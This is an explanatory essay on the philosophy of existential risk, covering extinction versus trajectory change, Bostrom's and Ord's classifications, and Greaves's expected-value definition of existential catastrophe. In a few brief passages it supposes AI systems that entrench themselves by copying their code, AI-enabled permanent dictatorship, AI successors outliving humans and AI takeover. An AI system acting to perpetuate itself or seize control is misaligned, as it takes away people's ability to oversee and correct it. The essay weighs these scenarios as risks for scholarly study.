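# Extinction risk, trajectory change and broad definitions of existential catastrophe

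## Extinction, existential catastrophe and trajectory change

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity prematurely, or that leaves people alive but permanently destroys most of the future's potential value. Existential risk is the chance of such an event. Both terms come from moral philosophy about the very long-term future. People who want to improve that future often sort their options into preventing extinction and making the future better if humanity survives. Preventing existential catastrophe falls under both, because humanity survives in many of the futures that count as existential catastrophes.

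### Why the far future carries weight

Philosophers who rank actions by their effects thousands or millions of years ahead usually do so by expected value, the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021) gives the example of a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning £300, which has an expected value of £3. It then applies the same method to the number of future people. If humanity lasted the billion years (ten million centuries) for which the Earth will stay habitable, with ten billion people living in each century, there would be 10<sup>17</sup> future lives. A 0.1% chance of lasting that long gives an expected 100 trillion lives, more than 10,000 times the number of people alive today, without counting any settlement of other planets.

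They add the moral premise that an event matters equally whenever it happens. For example, they think we should clearly save two people from torture in a hundred years' time rather than one person in ten years' time. Economists have good reason to discount future money, because people who expect to be richer later will get less from an extra pound, but this reason does not apply to pain and joy. If the future is vast and we should not discount it, this supports strong longtermism, which *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) defines as the view that impact on the far future is the most important feature of what we do today.

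None of this helps a decision-maker whose influence fades or becomes unpredictable after a few decades, as most influence does. The usual answer is that some effects last. Greaves and colleagues compare the world to a golf ball that the wind blows back and forth across a putting green until it drops into the hole, where it stays. They call such a condition a persistent state. Extinction is the obvious example, because humanity would almost certainly not evolve a second time. If we can change the probability that the world enters a persistent state, we can predictably change the far future.

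Greaves and MacAskill illustrate the stakes with the researcher Jason Matheny's 2007 estimate that a $20 billion asteroid deflection system could halve the risk of an extinction-level impact this century, from one in a million to one in two million. With 100 trillion expected lives at stake, a reduction of one in two million would save 50 million lives in expectation, at a cost of $400 each. Insecticide-treated bednets, their benchmark for short-term charity, save a life for about $4,000.

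The $400 figure depends on some contestable steps. The calculation gives full weight to a tiny change in probability because the stake is so large, and Greaves and MacAskill concede that their case may depend on treating very small probabilities in something like this way. It also counts the absence of future people as a loss. On a person-affecting view, we have reason to improve people's lives but no reason to create more people with good lives, so extinction would not be so bad. Someone who expects future lives to contain more suffering than happiness might even prefer extinction. Greaves and colleagues reply that people with these views should still care about the far future, because we can influence other persistent states besides extinction. They mention AI systems that come to make decisions for governments and could endure indefinitely by copying their code, and a warmer climate that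 leaves every later generation worse off.

Those examples belong to the other kind of option, in which humanity survives and the quality of its future is at stake. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord represents the future as a curve showing the value of humanity at each moment in time. The area under the curve is the total value of the future. A trajectory change is a lasting change in how good the future is. Writers who contrast it with existential risk use the term only for changes too small to count as existential catastrophes.

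The main reason for thinking that trajectory changes could last is lock-in. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) define lock-in as civilisation entering a state that it is extremely unlikely ever to leave, and they think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. Lock-in can be good or bad, since a permanent constitution, for example, could be vicious, mediocre or excellent.

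### Why extinction was too narrow

Extinction can be defined in more than one way. Human extinction means that no members of the human lineage remain, including descendant species and uploads (human minds that run on computers). Total extinction means that no intelligent life that originated on Earth remains, including AI. If AI systems outlived the last human and the last human descendant, that would be human extinction but not total extinction. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, uses "humanity" for all Earth-originating intelligent life, since he sees no reason to suppose that the boundary of a biological species matches what we value. Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, likewise count a civilisation of engineered or non-biological successors as human. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*,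 points out that humanity will end at some point, if only through the heat death of the universe, so extinction can be an existential catastrophe only if it comes too early.

Much of the early literature focused on extinction. Baum and colleagues list Carl Sagan, Derek Parfit, Yew-Kwang Ng and Matheny, writing between 1983 and 2007, as authors who prioritised extinction because it would cut off all future generations. Parfit's argument, which Bostrom quotes at length, compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war, though he supposed that most people would disagree. Civilisation is a few thousand years old and the Earth has perhaps a billion habitable years left, so killing the last 1% would prevent nearly all of civilisation's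 possible history.

The argument assumes that the surviving 1% eventually rebuild. If they never do, and their descendants live by subsistence farming until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, then the war that kills 99% of people also destroys most of what Parfit worried about losing. He singled out extinction because it would mean losing the future, which can also happen without extinction. Bostrom's definition, in use since 2002, therefore includes both premature extinction and the "permanent and drastic destruction" of humanity's potential for desirable development.

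Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, use a short story, their Example A, to argue for a broader definition of existential catastrophe. A totalitarian regime takes control of the Earth. Mass surveillance makes rebellion impossible, and no one can escape. The regime lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano throws up so much ash that farming fails for decades and everyone dies.

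If only extinction counts as an existential catastrophe, the catastrophe in this story is the eruption. Cotton-Barratt and Ord agree that the eruption was bad, but they hold that the worst of the damage came when the regime took hold. After that, it was only a matter of time before something wiped out humanity. The narrow definition therefore dates the catastrophe thousands of years too late, by which time most of humanity's future had already been lost. Someone living in the regime's first year would need another term for the loss that had just occurred.

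A defender of the narrow definition could reply that the regime mattered because it made extinction more likely, say by blocking the settlement of other planets, so "extinction risk" already covers the harm. This works for Example A, which ends in extinction, but not for all of the cases that Greaves collects. In one, a permanent dictatorship keeps most future people in very poor conditions. In another, extreme climate change permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support, without making extinction happen any sooner. In a third, a nuclear war or pandemic leaves a much smaller population living at subsistence level, and advanced civilisation never returns. In the dictatorship and climate cases, humanity could last as long as it otherwise would have and still lose most of the value of its future.

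Greaves also gives a reason for widening the definition that does not assume extinction would be terrible. People who doubt that extinction would be a great loss, or a loss at all, can still recognise a permanent world tyranny as a catastrophe on the largest scale, and they need a term for it. Greaves herself counts any event about as bad as premature extinction, or worse, as an existential catastrophe. She leaves open what should count for people who reject that benchmark.

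The name "existential catastrophe" is awkward for the wider concept because "existential" suggests that something's existence is at stake, while the concept also covers outcomes such as a permanent dictatorship, in which everyone may go on existing. Greaves has some sympathy with this complaint but keeps the word for continuity, adding that the existence of a flourishing future is at stake. Cotton-Barratt and Ord prefer "extinction risk" wherever that term will do, because everyone understands it.

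Specialists also sometimes conflate existential catastrophe with extinction. In *Existential risk, and an alternative framework*, a comment on Ord's essay, MacAskill points to a passage that treats 20 percentage points of existential risk as leaving an 80% chance of survival. That follows only if every existential catastrophe kills everyone. If half of the 20 points came from dictatorships and failed recoveries, the chance of survival would be 90%.

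### Two contrasts

That slip conflates the distinction between extinction and survival with the distinction between existential catastrophes, whether or not anyone survives them, and smaller lasting changes. The futures below show where the two distinctions differ. The percentages are invented and measure each future against the best possible one.

| Future | Worth | Does humanity survive? | Existential catastrophe? |
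|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction next century | 0% | No | Yes |
| Permanent global tyranny | 3% | Yes | Yes |
| Free societies that squander most of their opportunities for good | 40% | Yes | Depends on the threshold |
| Flourishing, with one entrenched injustice | 95% | Yes | No |

In *Announcing: Existential Choices Debate Week*, the Effective Altruism Forum (2025) asked its members, who are interested in how to do the most good, whether extra effort should go to reducing the chance of extinction or to raising the value of futures in which we survive. The organisers put preventing an immortal dictatorship or permanent pre-industrial scarcity on the "value" side, along with every modest improvement. Bostrom's definition groups those two futures with extinction.

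A broad definition of existential catastrophe does not change the distinction between extinction and survival. Whether anyone is left alive does not depend on what we call the outcome, although people can still dispute whether AI successors should count as "anyone". The broad definition does make it harder to distinguish existential catastrophe from trajectory change, for two reasons. First, as more surviving futures count as catastrophes, fewer are left for "trajectory change" to describe. Second, the boundary now has to be set somewhere on a scale of value, and the third row of the table shows why this is difficult. A future worth 40% of the best has lost 60%, so it is a catastrophe if the threshold is a loss of half, but not if the threshold is a loss of nine-tenths. Greaves, whose preferred definition measures the loss in expected value, suggests 90%, allows that 50% would also be reasonable,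 and calls the choice "somewhat vague or arbitrary".

According to MacAskill, the difficulty arises for the quality of the future and hardly at all for survival. In Ord's framework, the value of the future is its average value over time multiplied by its duration, so raising either factor improves it. Duration is close to all-or-nothing because humanity will plausibly either die out within the next thousand years or last for billions, with little probability in between. It therefore makes sense to focus only on "drastic" changes to duration. But the average value could settle anywhere from the best possible to the worst possible, so MacAskill sees no similar reason to ignore smaller changes to it.

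This leaves three questions about the broad definitions.

Example A and Greaves's cases show that some bad trajectories count as existential catastrophes, but those cases are extreme. How many others count depends largely on whether the definition measures what humanity could still achieve or what we should expect it to achieve, and on how permanent the loss must be. If most of the bad futures that worry people qualify, then someone who works to prevent a lasting dictatorship is reducing existential risk, even if they don't call it that.

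MacAskill and Assadi argue that the values of possible futures do not cluster almost entirely near zero and near one very high value. If they did, something other than a chosen threshold might separate the two classes. Any line drawn between the clusters would sort futures the same way, so the choice between 50% and 90% would hardly matter.

Bostrom thought that separating existential catastrophe from other outcomes would help people set priorities when altruism is scarce. He proposed a rule of thumb, maxipok, which tells us to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule is useful only if the actions that best reduce existential risk are still among the best once we also count smaller lasting changes. Sometimes a single action reduces the risk of both existential catastrophe and smaller lasting harm. A participant in the Effective Altruism Forum's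 discussion thought that preventing an AI takeover might be the most valuable work on either side of the debate, and compared it to avoiding a serious car crash, which could kill you or leave you alive but much worse off.

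## Catastrophe as lost potential

The most common definitions of existential catastrophe are based on potential, meaning what humanity or its successors could still achieve. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom's 2013 wording, which is probably the most cited, adds that the extinction must be premature and that the potential is "for desirable future development". The second addition excludes the potential to do harm, so making a future atrocity impossible doesn't count as a loss of potential.

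### Bostrom's four classes

Bostrom sorts existential catastrophes by how they relate to technological maturity, a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible. A mature civilisation could settle other star systems, redesign human biology and build artificial minds. He uses maturity as the reference point because a civilisation with those abilities could create far more value than ours can.

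The first class is extinction before maturity, which the impact of an asteroid several kilometres across could cause. Bostrom calls this class "human extinction", but he uses "humanity" so broadly that only total extinction belongs in it. If AI systems killed every human and carried on without us, the result would belong in another class. He counts every premature extinction as an existential catastrophe, even one that would be fairly benign according to some theories of value.

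In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches maturity. One form is unrecovered collapse. For example, a war destroys modern civilisation, and the survivors cannot rebuild it because earlier generations used up the easily extracted coal, oil and ores. Another is recurrent collapse, in which civilisation keeps rebuilding and falling again. Bostrom thinks this would need an unusual cause, strong enough to destroy civilisation every time but never strong enough to cause extinction, and that the cycle is less likely to continue over longer periods.

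The remaining form of stagnation is plateauing, in which progress levels off, perhaps somewhat above today's level. A stable world government might block new technology, as in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. Even if the people living on such a plateau were healthy and content, their future would be an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's scheme because humanity would never reach maturity, which is the test for this class.

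Flawed realisation means that humanity reaches maturity, but the result is "dismally and irremediably flawed". Bostrom uses "dismally" to mean that only a small part of the possible value can be realised, and "irremediably" to mean that no one can feasibly fix this later. In some cases the technology never serves a good purpose. For instance, machines without consciousness might replace biological minds, leaving a rich and capable civilisation with nobody to enjoy the wealth. In other cases the technology serves a good purpose at first, but this cannot last. Civilisation might split into factions that can never reunite and that use up resources in a race to colonise space.

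In subsequent ruination, a civilisation reaches maturity with good prospects that could have lasted, then loses them, perhaps to hostile aliens. Bostrom includes this class for completeness. He doesn't think we can do anything about it now except reach maturity in good condition.

The first two classes are descriptive, since we can tell whether humanity has died out or stopped short of maturity without deciding what makes a future good. The other two require a value judgement. A lasting tyranny can therefore count as an existential catastrophe for different reasons. If it keeps technology from maturing, it counts as stagnation, however bad life under it is. If it has mature technology, we have to judge how much of the possible value it realises. A tyranny that falls after ten years doesn't count for either reason. In 2002 Bostrom classed a "Nazi-style Reich lasting for a decade" as extremely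 horrible but endurable, because humanity could eventually recover.

### Ord's collapse and dystopia

Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, shortened the definition to "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He doesn't list extinction separately, since it would also destroy that potential. He also drops the word "desirable", which causes a small problem. Maheshwari, in *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?*, a review of the book, points out that the futures open to us include genocides and long periods of mass suffering. If our potential includes every future open to us, then extinction is bad partly because it prevents these ones, which is an odd reason to consider it bad. Maheshwari suggests counting only the good futures, much as Bostrom's wording already does.

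Ord classifies existential catastrophes by the kind of world they lock in: one without humans, one without civilisation (unrecoverable collapse), or one where civilisation continues in a terrible form with little or no value (unrecoverable dystopia). EA Forum's *Existential catastrophe* explains that a collapse must be both global and irreversible to qualify. Parfit's 99% war would not qualify if the survivors rebuilt civilisation after a thousand years.

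Ord divides dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. In an enforced dystopia, some people want the system and impose it on everyone else. George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* is the best-known example, and the totalitarian regime in Example A is another.

An undesired dystopia is one that nobody wants. The EA Forum's entry on dystopia illustrates this with a thought experiment by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which a society has two rules. Everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must join in killing anyone who breaks either rule. Each person obeys because the others would kill them if they didn't, and the others would join in because refusing is also punishable by death. Everyone would be better off if they all stopped at once, but no one can safely stop alone. The system needs no dictator, and removing any one person would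 not end it.

In a desired dystopia, most people are satisfied but are making an enormous mistake. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes Ord's examples, which include worlds where people never recognise some major form of harm or injustice, and worlds where we deliberately replace ourselves with machines that cannot feel, without realising how much less valuable the machines are. Bostrom makes a similar point with a story about a genie that reliably grants humanity one wish for its future. Even if everyone agreed on the wish, they might choose a dismally flawed future that looked to them like the best one available.

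A mistake must be very large to create a desired dystopia. One entrenched injustice might reduce a flourishing society's potential only slightly, but if it affected most of the minds that would ever exist, the loss could be large enough to count as one.

Ord also accepts that a catastrophe can happen without a visible disaster. If our potential greatly exceeds what we have now, permanently locking in the present state of civilisation would be an existential catastrophe. He compares this to parents who choose not to educate their child. The child doesn't suffer at the time, but the choice may have locked in a much worse life.

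The two schemes cover much the same futures but group them differently.

| Future | Class in Bostrom | Class in Ord |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors of a nuclear war never rebuild | Permanent stagnation | Unrecoverable collapse |
| A world government freezes technology at today's level for good | Permanent stagnation | Unrecoverable dystopia |
| A tyranny with mature technology rules permanently | Flawed realisation | Unrecoverable dystopia |
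| People willingly give way to machines that cannot feel | Flawed realisation | Unrecoverable dystopia |
| Aliens wipe out a young, flourishing, mature civilisation | Subsequent ruination | Extinction |

Both definitions are broad enough to include the frozen world in the second row. Ord's scheme classes it as a dystopia by elimination, since people and civilisation both survive. Whether it has lost most of its potential depends on moral theory. The EA Forum's entry imagines a world where everyone permanently lives as well as the most privileged people in today's richest countries. A classical utilitarian, who wants the greatest total happiness, could call that a dystopia, because a world designed to produce good experiences would contain vastly more happiness. But someone who cares mainly about preventing suffering might not mind the world of unfeeling machines.

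### Three readings of "potential"

So far, "potential" has meant roughly what we could still achieve. That is precise enough to assess a world with no people, but not one where a good future is still possible, though very unlikely. Ord says he deliberately leaves open how the set of possible futures determines our potential. Greaves considers three ways of making "potential" precise.

The simplest reading identifies potential with the value of the best future still possible. On this reading, potential can fall but never rise, since a future that was once impossible cannot become possible later. Greaves compares losing potential to skipping a party where you would have met the love of your life, which closes off one possible future, perhaps for good. An existential catastrophe is then an event that drastically lowers the value of the best remaining future, and the loss is permanent by definition.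 The reading suits losses such as galaxies receding beyond our reach, because we can recognize them without estimating how likely we were to settle those galaxies. Ord estimates in *The precipice* that we lose about one part in five billion of our potential this way each year.

Greaves has two objections. The first is that perhaps no event would make a good future strictly impossible. Even after extinction, a random quantum fluctuation could in principle reassemble humanity atom by atom. The probability is extremely small but not zero, so the best possible future would be as good as before and extinction would not reduce our potential.

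Her second objection, which doesn't depend on exotic physics, uses a case she calls "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch". A totalitarian regime takes over the world. Its structure and technology make it very likely to last until humanity dies out, but there is about a 1% chance that someone will overthrow it. Suppose a free future is worth 100, a lasting dictatorship is worth nothing, and a free future would have been certain without the takeover. The best possible future is worth 100 both before and after the takeover, because people might escape and build the same free future. Measured this way, no potential has been lost, although the takeover has cut the chance of a free future from 100% to 1%.

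Now suppose the regime eventually closes off the last chance of escape. The value of the best possible future falls from 100 to zero, and on this reading the existential catastrophe happens only then. This is the same kind of mistake as dating the catastrophe in Example A to the volcanic eruption. Nearly all the damage came with the takeover, which moved 99 percentage points of probability from the free future to the dictatorship, while closing the escape route moved only the last one. If we used this reading of potential to decide which event was more worth preventing, we would choose the wrong one.

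Cotton-Barratt and Ord raised the same problem in 2015 with their Example B, in which a totalitarian regime takes over and leaves only a slight chance of ever escaping. They argue that Bostrom's definition doesn't settle whether this is an existential catastrophe, and that either answer is strange. If it isn't, the concept excludes exactly the kind of event it is meant to cover. If it is, and humanity later escapes and recovers, we will have called a temporary loss "permanent". They conclude that "potential isn't binary", and that the regime curtails it without eliminating it.

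Bostrom could reply that he calls a flaw irremediable if no one can feasibly put it right, and a 1% chance of success may not make a remedy feasible. Ord's 2020 book addresses the case more directly. It counts a catastrophe as existential even if "some remote chance of recovery" remains, because very little of our potential is left. This is the right verdict on Example B, but it rules out the simplest reading of "potential" as the value of the best possible future. On that reading, a remote chance of full recovery would leave all our potential intact. Ord's claim that very little is left holds only if an unlikely future counts for less than a likely one.

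On Greaves's second reading, potential is expected value, so each possible future's value is weighted by its probability. With the same numbers, potential falls from 100 to 1 when the regime takes over, so the takeover is the catastrophe even though people might escape. If they do escape, we can describe this as a huge loss followed by a huge gain, without having to say in retrospect that the takeover was harmless.

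The third reading, which Ord also considers, is the expected value of the future assuming humanity takes the best possible course of action. This is closer to how we talk about a person's potential. When we say a lazy student has the potential to be a doctor, we mean she could become one if she worked, even if we don't expect her to.

Greaves objects that many existential catastrophes are catastrophic because we do not expect humanity to act well in them. If everyone acted as well as possible, including the dictator and the guards, the regime would be gone in days, so a definition that assumes such conduct misses the problem it was meant to identify. The same is true of Ord's other dystopias. People in the electric-shock society would agree to stop, and people in a desired dystopia would look for their mistake and correct it. The main losses left would be extinction and collapses that even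 the best conduct could not reverse.

We could save the third reading by asking what the regime's subjects could achieve and treating the rulers as part of their circumstances, since the subjects may be unable to escape however well they act. But then we have to decide who belongs to the "humanity" that acts and who is an obstacle, and in the electric-shock society every person is both. Maheshwari similarly questions Ord's habit of treating humanity as a single agent. People are spread across places and generations and have no procedure for deciding as a group, so it is unclear what it would mean for humanity to choose the best course.

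### Does potential reduce to expected value?

Greaves concludes that definitions based on potential are fine in principle, but that on the best understanding of "potential" they are equivalent in theory to definitions based on expected value. She prefers to use expected value directly. She argues by elimination among three readings of "potential", so anyone who wants to keep it as a separate idea needs either a fourth reading or one that avoids her objections.

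One natural option is to count only live possibilities, meaning futures with a realistic chance of happening. This excludes the quantum fluctuation and, if we ignore anything below 5%, the 1% chance of escape. Greaves replies that whether a possibility is live depends on its probability, and that once we are using probabilities, it is most natural to move to expected value. We could use probabilities only to set a cut-off, without averaging, but this gives bad results. Suppose a takeover reduces the chance of a free future from 99% to 6%. The free future is still live under the 5% cut-off, so our potential would count as unchanged, even though we have lost nearly all of our chance of reaching it.

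We could also treat potential as an ability. Bostrom argues that we may be deeply confused about what makes a future good, and that we should therefore preserve our ability to recognise value and steer towards it. The dictatorship takes this ability away from nearly everyone on the day it seizes power, whatever the chance of a later escape, and we can see that without knowing what the best future would contain. But a population with a 50% chance of overthrowing the regime has kept more of its ability to steer than one with a 1% chance, and probability is the only obvious way to measure the difference. Bostrom wants to preserve the ability because doing so makes a valuable future more likely, and the expected-value definition already takes that into account.

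Counting the options that remain would not help either. In an online discussion of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's report, one commenter expected any objective count of options to become a count of particles and their possible arrangements, which we don't care about. The commenter still preferred "potential" to expected value for everyday use, because it has a clearer practical meaning and works across many value systems. This fits Greaves's conclusion, since two definitions can be equivalent in theory while one is easier to use. The advantage seems modest, though. People with different values can agree that an unrecoverable collapse destroys most of our potential, but they can agree just as easily that it destroys most of the future's expected value. If they disagree about a comfortable world with frozen technology, they will still disagree whichever term they use.

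Futures that were never likely to go well pose a more serious challenge to the equivalence. Suppose that humanity has only ever had a 1% chance of reaching technological maturity, that a mature future is worth 100, and that the alternative is a plateau worth 5. The expected value of the future is then about 6. If we end up on the plateau, it falls to 5. This loss of about a sixth is too small to count as an existential catastrophe on any definition that requires losing most of the expected value. Yet on Bostrom's scheme the plateau is permanent stagnation, and humanity has missed out on 95% of what it could have achieved.

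Cotton-Barratt and Ord read Bostrom as comparing our prospects with the most optimistic potential we could reach, so that failing to make a great leap forward is itself a catastrophe. They prefer to keep the word "catastrophe" for events that make our prospects worse. For example, if life never arises on a planet where it might have, they find it odd to call the billions of empty years one long catastrophe.

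Someone who shares Bostrom's view could therefore combine two of Greaves's readings, taking the best possible future as the standard and using expected value to measure how far short of it we now are. The dictatorship scores 1 out of 100 and the plateau scores 5, so both are catastrophes. This definition correctly counts the dictatorship despite its 1% chance of escape, and it is not equivalent to one that measures the loss from what we previously expected. But it is awkward for pessimists. If humanity today has a 5% chance of an excellent future and a 95% chance of a worthless one, we are already as badly off as the people on the plateau, although nothing has happened to us. We would start out in an existential catastrophe, and trying to turn a probably mediocre future into an excellent one, which most people would call trajectory change, would be trying to escape it.

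## Catastrophe as lost expected value

Cotton-Barratt and Ord avoid this problem by defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. They measure the loss from what we could expect just before the event, rather than from the best future we could reach, so a poor outlook isn't a catastrophe unless an event makes it much worse.

The definition allows one existential catastrophe to follow another. In Example B, with the numbers from the narrow escape hatch, the takeover reduces expected value from 100 to 1, and closing off the escape route later reduces it from 1 to zero. Cotton-Barratt and Ord count both events because each destroys most of the expected value that remained.

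Two existential catastrophes can therefore differ enormously in size. If humanity survived almost until the heat death of the universe and died out a year early, its extinction would count as an existential catastrophe when judged from just before the end, because it would destroy all the remaining value, even though hardly any remained. From today's perspective, surviving that long would be wonderful news. Anyone who uses the definition to set priorities has to choose a date from which to judge the loss, and for present decisions the natural choice is today.

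"Value" here means whatever we care about. In an online discussion of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's report, one commenter objected that Christians would then have to count irrefutable proof that their religion was a hoax as an existential catastrophe. A reply defending the report accepted that the definition deliberately leaves value subjective. People with different moral views can use the same definition and disagree about which events meet it, whereas they would mostly agree on whether humanity had gone extinct.

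### Greaves's formula

It is unclear which value "a large fraction of expected value" refers to. Suppose that distant aliens have lives worth 900, and that we expect humanity's future to add 100. A permanent tyranny that cuts our contribution to 5 destroys 95% of the value of humanity's future, but only 9.5% of the value in the universe. The tyranny shouldn't count as a minor loss just because the aliens are doing well. Greaves therefore measures the loss as a fraction of the value of humanity's future, which she defines as the value that would disappear if humanity went extinct immediately but painlessly.

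On her version, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

E[V, p] − E[V, p<sub>C</sub>] > α × (E[V, p] − E[V, p<sub>X</sub>])

The symbols have the following meanings:

- V is the value of everything that happens, in whatever way the world turns out.
- p is a set of probabilities for the ways the world could turn out, and E[V, p] is the expected value of V using those probabilities.
- p<sub>C</sub> is what those probabilities become when we suppose that C happens.
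- X is the immediate but painless extinction of humanity, and p<sub>X</sub> is what the probabilities become when we suppose that X happens.
- α is the threshold, a large fraction below 1, for which Greaves suggests 90% or 50%.

The left side is the expected loss from the event, and the right side is a fraction α of the expected loss from extinction. In the example with the aliens, expected value is 1,000 now, 900 if humanity goes extinct and 905 under the tyranny. Extinction would reduce it by 100 and the tyranny by 95, so the tyranny counts as an existential catastrophe even with a threshold of 90%. An event that reduced expected value to 940 would cause a loss of 60, which is enough only with the lower threshold. If α were 1, immediate painless extinction would not count, since the two sides would be equal.

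Both sides are differences between outcomes, so adding the same amount to the value of every outcome, and thus moving the zero point, wouldn't change the result. Greaves ranks uncertain prospects by expected value because it is the orthodox measure, but her approach doesn't depend on it, and people who prefer another measure can use that instead.

In *Not all extinctions are equal*, Akova (2026) distinguishes between the badness of humanity's absence after an extinction and the badness of how the extinction happens, including whether people suffer and whether they consent. An asteroid impact and a voluntary, painless end to reproduction would both leave the world without people, but the impact would also cause terrible suffering. This distinction helps to explain why Greaves uses a painless extinction as the benchmark, since that excludes the harm of suffering.

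### Actual loss and expected loss

Greaves considers it a reasonable alternative to judge an event instead by what actually follows from it, so that an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the actual value of humanity's future. If a dictatorship took over the world with the help of AI and looked permanent, people would naturally call the takeover an existential catastrophe. But by this definition they couldn't be certain, because they would be wrong if the regime fell soon enough. They could still speak of existential risk beforehand, and preventing a takeover that would probably last would still reduce that risk.

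Trivial acts cause more trouble for this version. Suppose you help someone across the road. The few seconds this takes affect when that person meets other people, and eventually which children come to exist. A century later, these effects lead to a permanent totalitarian regime. Your help brought about the loss of most of the future's value, so on this version it was an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this "arguably a little strange" but not clearly wrong. It would not give us a reason to stop people helping others across roads, because as far as anyone could have known, refusing to help was just as likely to lead to a dictatorship.

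We could exclude the road-crossing by counting only harms that are part of the event itself. This works fairly well for ordinary disasters. The deaths in the 2004 Boxing Day tsunami were part of the tsunami, while nothing bad happens during the crossing. But most of the harm from a totalitarian takeover, or from extinction, comes after the event, so this rule would also exclude the central examples of existential catastrophe.

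Another way is to require that the harm follow predictably from the event, or that small changes in circumstances would not have prevented it. The road-crossing fails both tests. Greaves replies that once predictability matters, it is more natural to use expected value from the start. Helping someone across the road hardly changes the expected value of the future, so it isn't an existential catastrophe however badly things turn out.

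The two versions can differ on past events. A commenter in the online discussion gave the example of the prehistoric Toba eruption, which they said left about 1,000 breeding pairs of humans. If the chance of extinction at that time was above 90%, the eruption was an existential catastrophe in terms of expected loss, but not in terms of actual loss, because humanity recovered. The choice of version matters much less when we are deciding what to prevent, because we have to act on expectations either way.

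### Whose probabilities count

Expected value depends on probabilities, and people disagree about those. Cotton-Barratt and Ord stipulate that they mean objective probabilities. The online discussion shows why. If people think a comet strike is very unlikely, and astronomers then find a comet heading for Earth, their estimate of the future's expected value collapses. But the discovery did not cause the danger, and it may allow us to deflect the comet. One commenter pointed out that if bad news could be an existential catastrophe, we could keep expected value high by not looking into existential risks.

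Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives another example. Learning that the universe is much smaller than we thought would lower our expectations for the future, so it could be an existential catastrophe on a definition that uses our own probabilities. Carlsmith also wants a standard for how carefully someone must have thought about the probabilities. Suppose a person says there is a 50% chance that some event would be an existential catastrophe. This makes more sense if they mean that they might come to think so after six months of reflection than if they mean that they are unsure what they currently believe.

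Greaves prefers evidential probabilities, which measure how strongly someone's evidence supports a claim, whatever that person believes. She holds that there is a fact about how strong this support is, even when it is hard to work out. If a bad day or a tingle in the little finger makes someone despair of humanity's future, their evidence hasn't changed, so the expected value of the future hasn't changed. In principle, this meets Carlsmith's demand for a standard, but it gives no procedure for finding the right number.

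Evidential probabilities still vary between people and over time, so Greaves accepts that an event counts as an existential catastrophe only relative to an evaluator and a date. We might use the speaker's evidence or the evidence available to humanity as a whole. The two can give different answers because, for example, people planning a coup know more about its prospects than everyone else does.

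Greaves starts with the evaluator's probabilities before the event and asks how they change on the supposition that it happens, though this supposition can be made in more than one way. Greaves argues that comparing the evaluator's actual probabilities before and after the event would produce errors in both directions. Extinction wouldn't lower anyone's expectations, because nobody would be left with any evidence. A dictatorship could become permanent without anyone noticing, so people would reasonably go on expecting to recover. Conversely, fresh evidence about a takeover years earlier could sharply lower their expectations, although nothing new had gone wrong.

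### Conditioning and imaging

Conditioning on an event means changing the probabilities as we should if we learned that it had happened. Imaging on an event means changing them to reflect only what it would cause. Fusco illustrates the difference in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*. Suppose you don't know how rich you are. If you learn that you own a Rolex, you should think it more likely that you are rich, because it is mostly rich people who buy them, so conditioning on owning one raises the probability that you are rich. But buying a Rolex would make you poorer, so imaging on owning one lowers that probability.

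Greaves takes imaging from the debate over Newcomb's problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes. In the problem, you can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. The opaque box contains $1 million if a reliable predictor expected you to take it alone, and nothing otherwise. Conditioning favours taking only the opaque box, because that choice is strong evidence that the box contains the million. Imaging favours taking both, because your choice cannot change what is in the opaque box, and the transparent one adds $1,000 either way.

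Greaves applies the two methods to a case she calls "Secret lock-in". A totalitarian dictatorship takes over the world and makes life grim for nearly everyone. A resistance movement forms, and people reasonably hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. In fact, powerful AI technology has made the regime permanent, but only its inner circle knows this. Greaves considers what each method implies about the day everyone else finds out, if they ever do.

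Suppose the regime has a 10% chance of being permanent, given the public's evidence. A future in which it falls is worth 100, and a future in which it lasts is worth nothing, the same as extinction. The public then discovers proof that the regime is permanent.

| | Chance that the regime is permanent | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Before the discovery | 10% | 90 |
| Conditioning on the discovery | 100% | 0 |
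| Imaging on the discovery | 10% | 90 |

If we condition on the discovery, expected value falls by 90, as much as it would from extinction, so the discovery counts as an existential catastrophe. If we image on it instead, expected value doesn't change, because finding out that the regime is permanent does not make it permanent. Imaging moves the probability of each possible world where people find no proof to worlds where they do find it and that are otherwise as similar as causation allows. If the regime was going to fall in the original world, it still falls in the new ones, and the proof people find there is misleading. Imaging would show a loss if the news itself did harm, for instance by persuading the resistance to abandon a fight it could have won.

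Greaves prefers the result from imaging, under which the discovery is evidence of a catastrophe but not itself a catastrophe. The same reasoning applies to Carlsmith's example, since an astronomer's announcement does not shrink the universe. People who would take one box in Newcomb's problem can accept this too, because the definition only classifies events. They could use imaging to classify events and conditioning to decide how to act.

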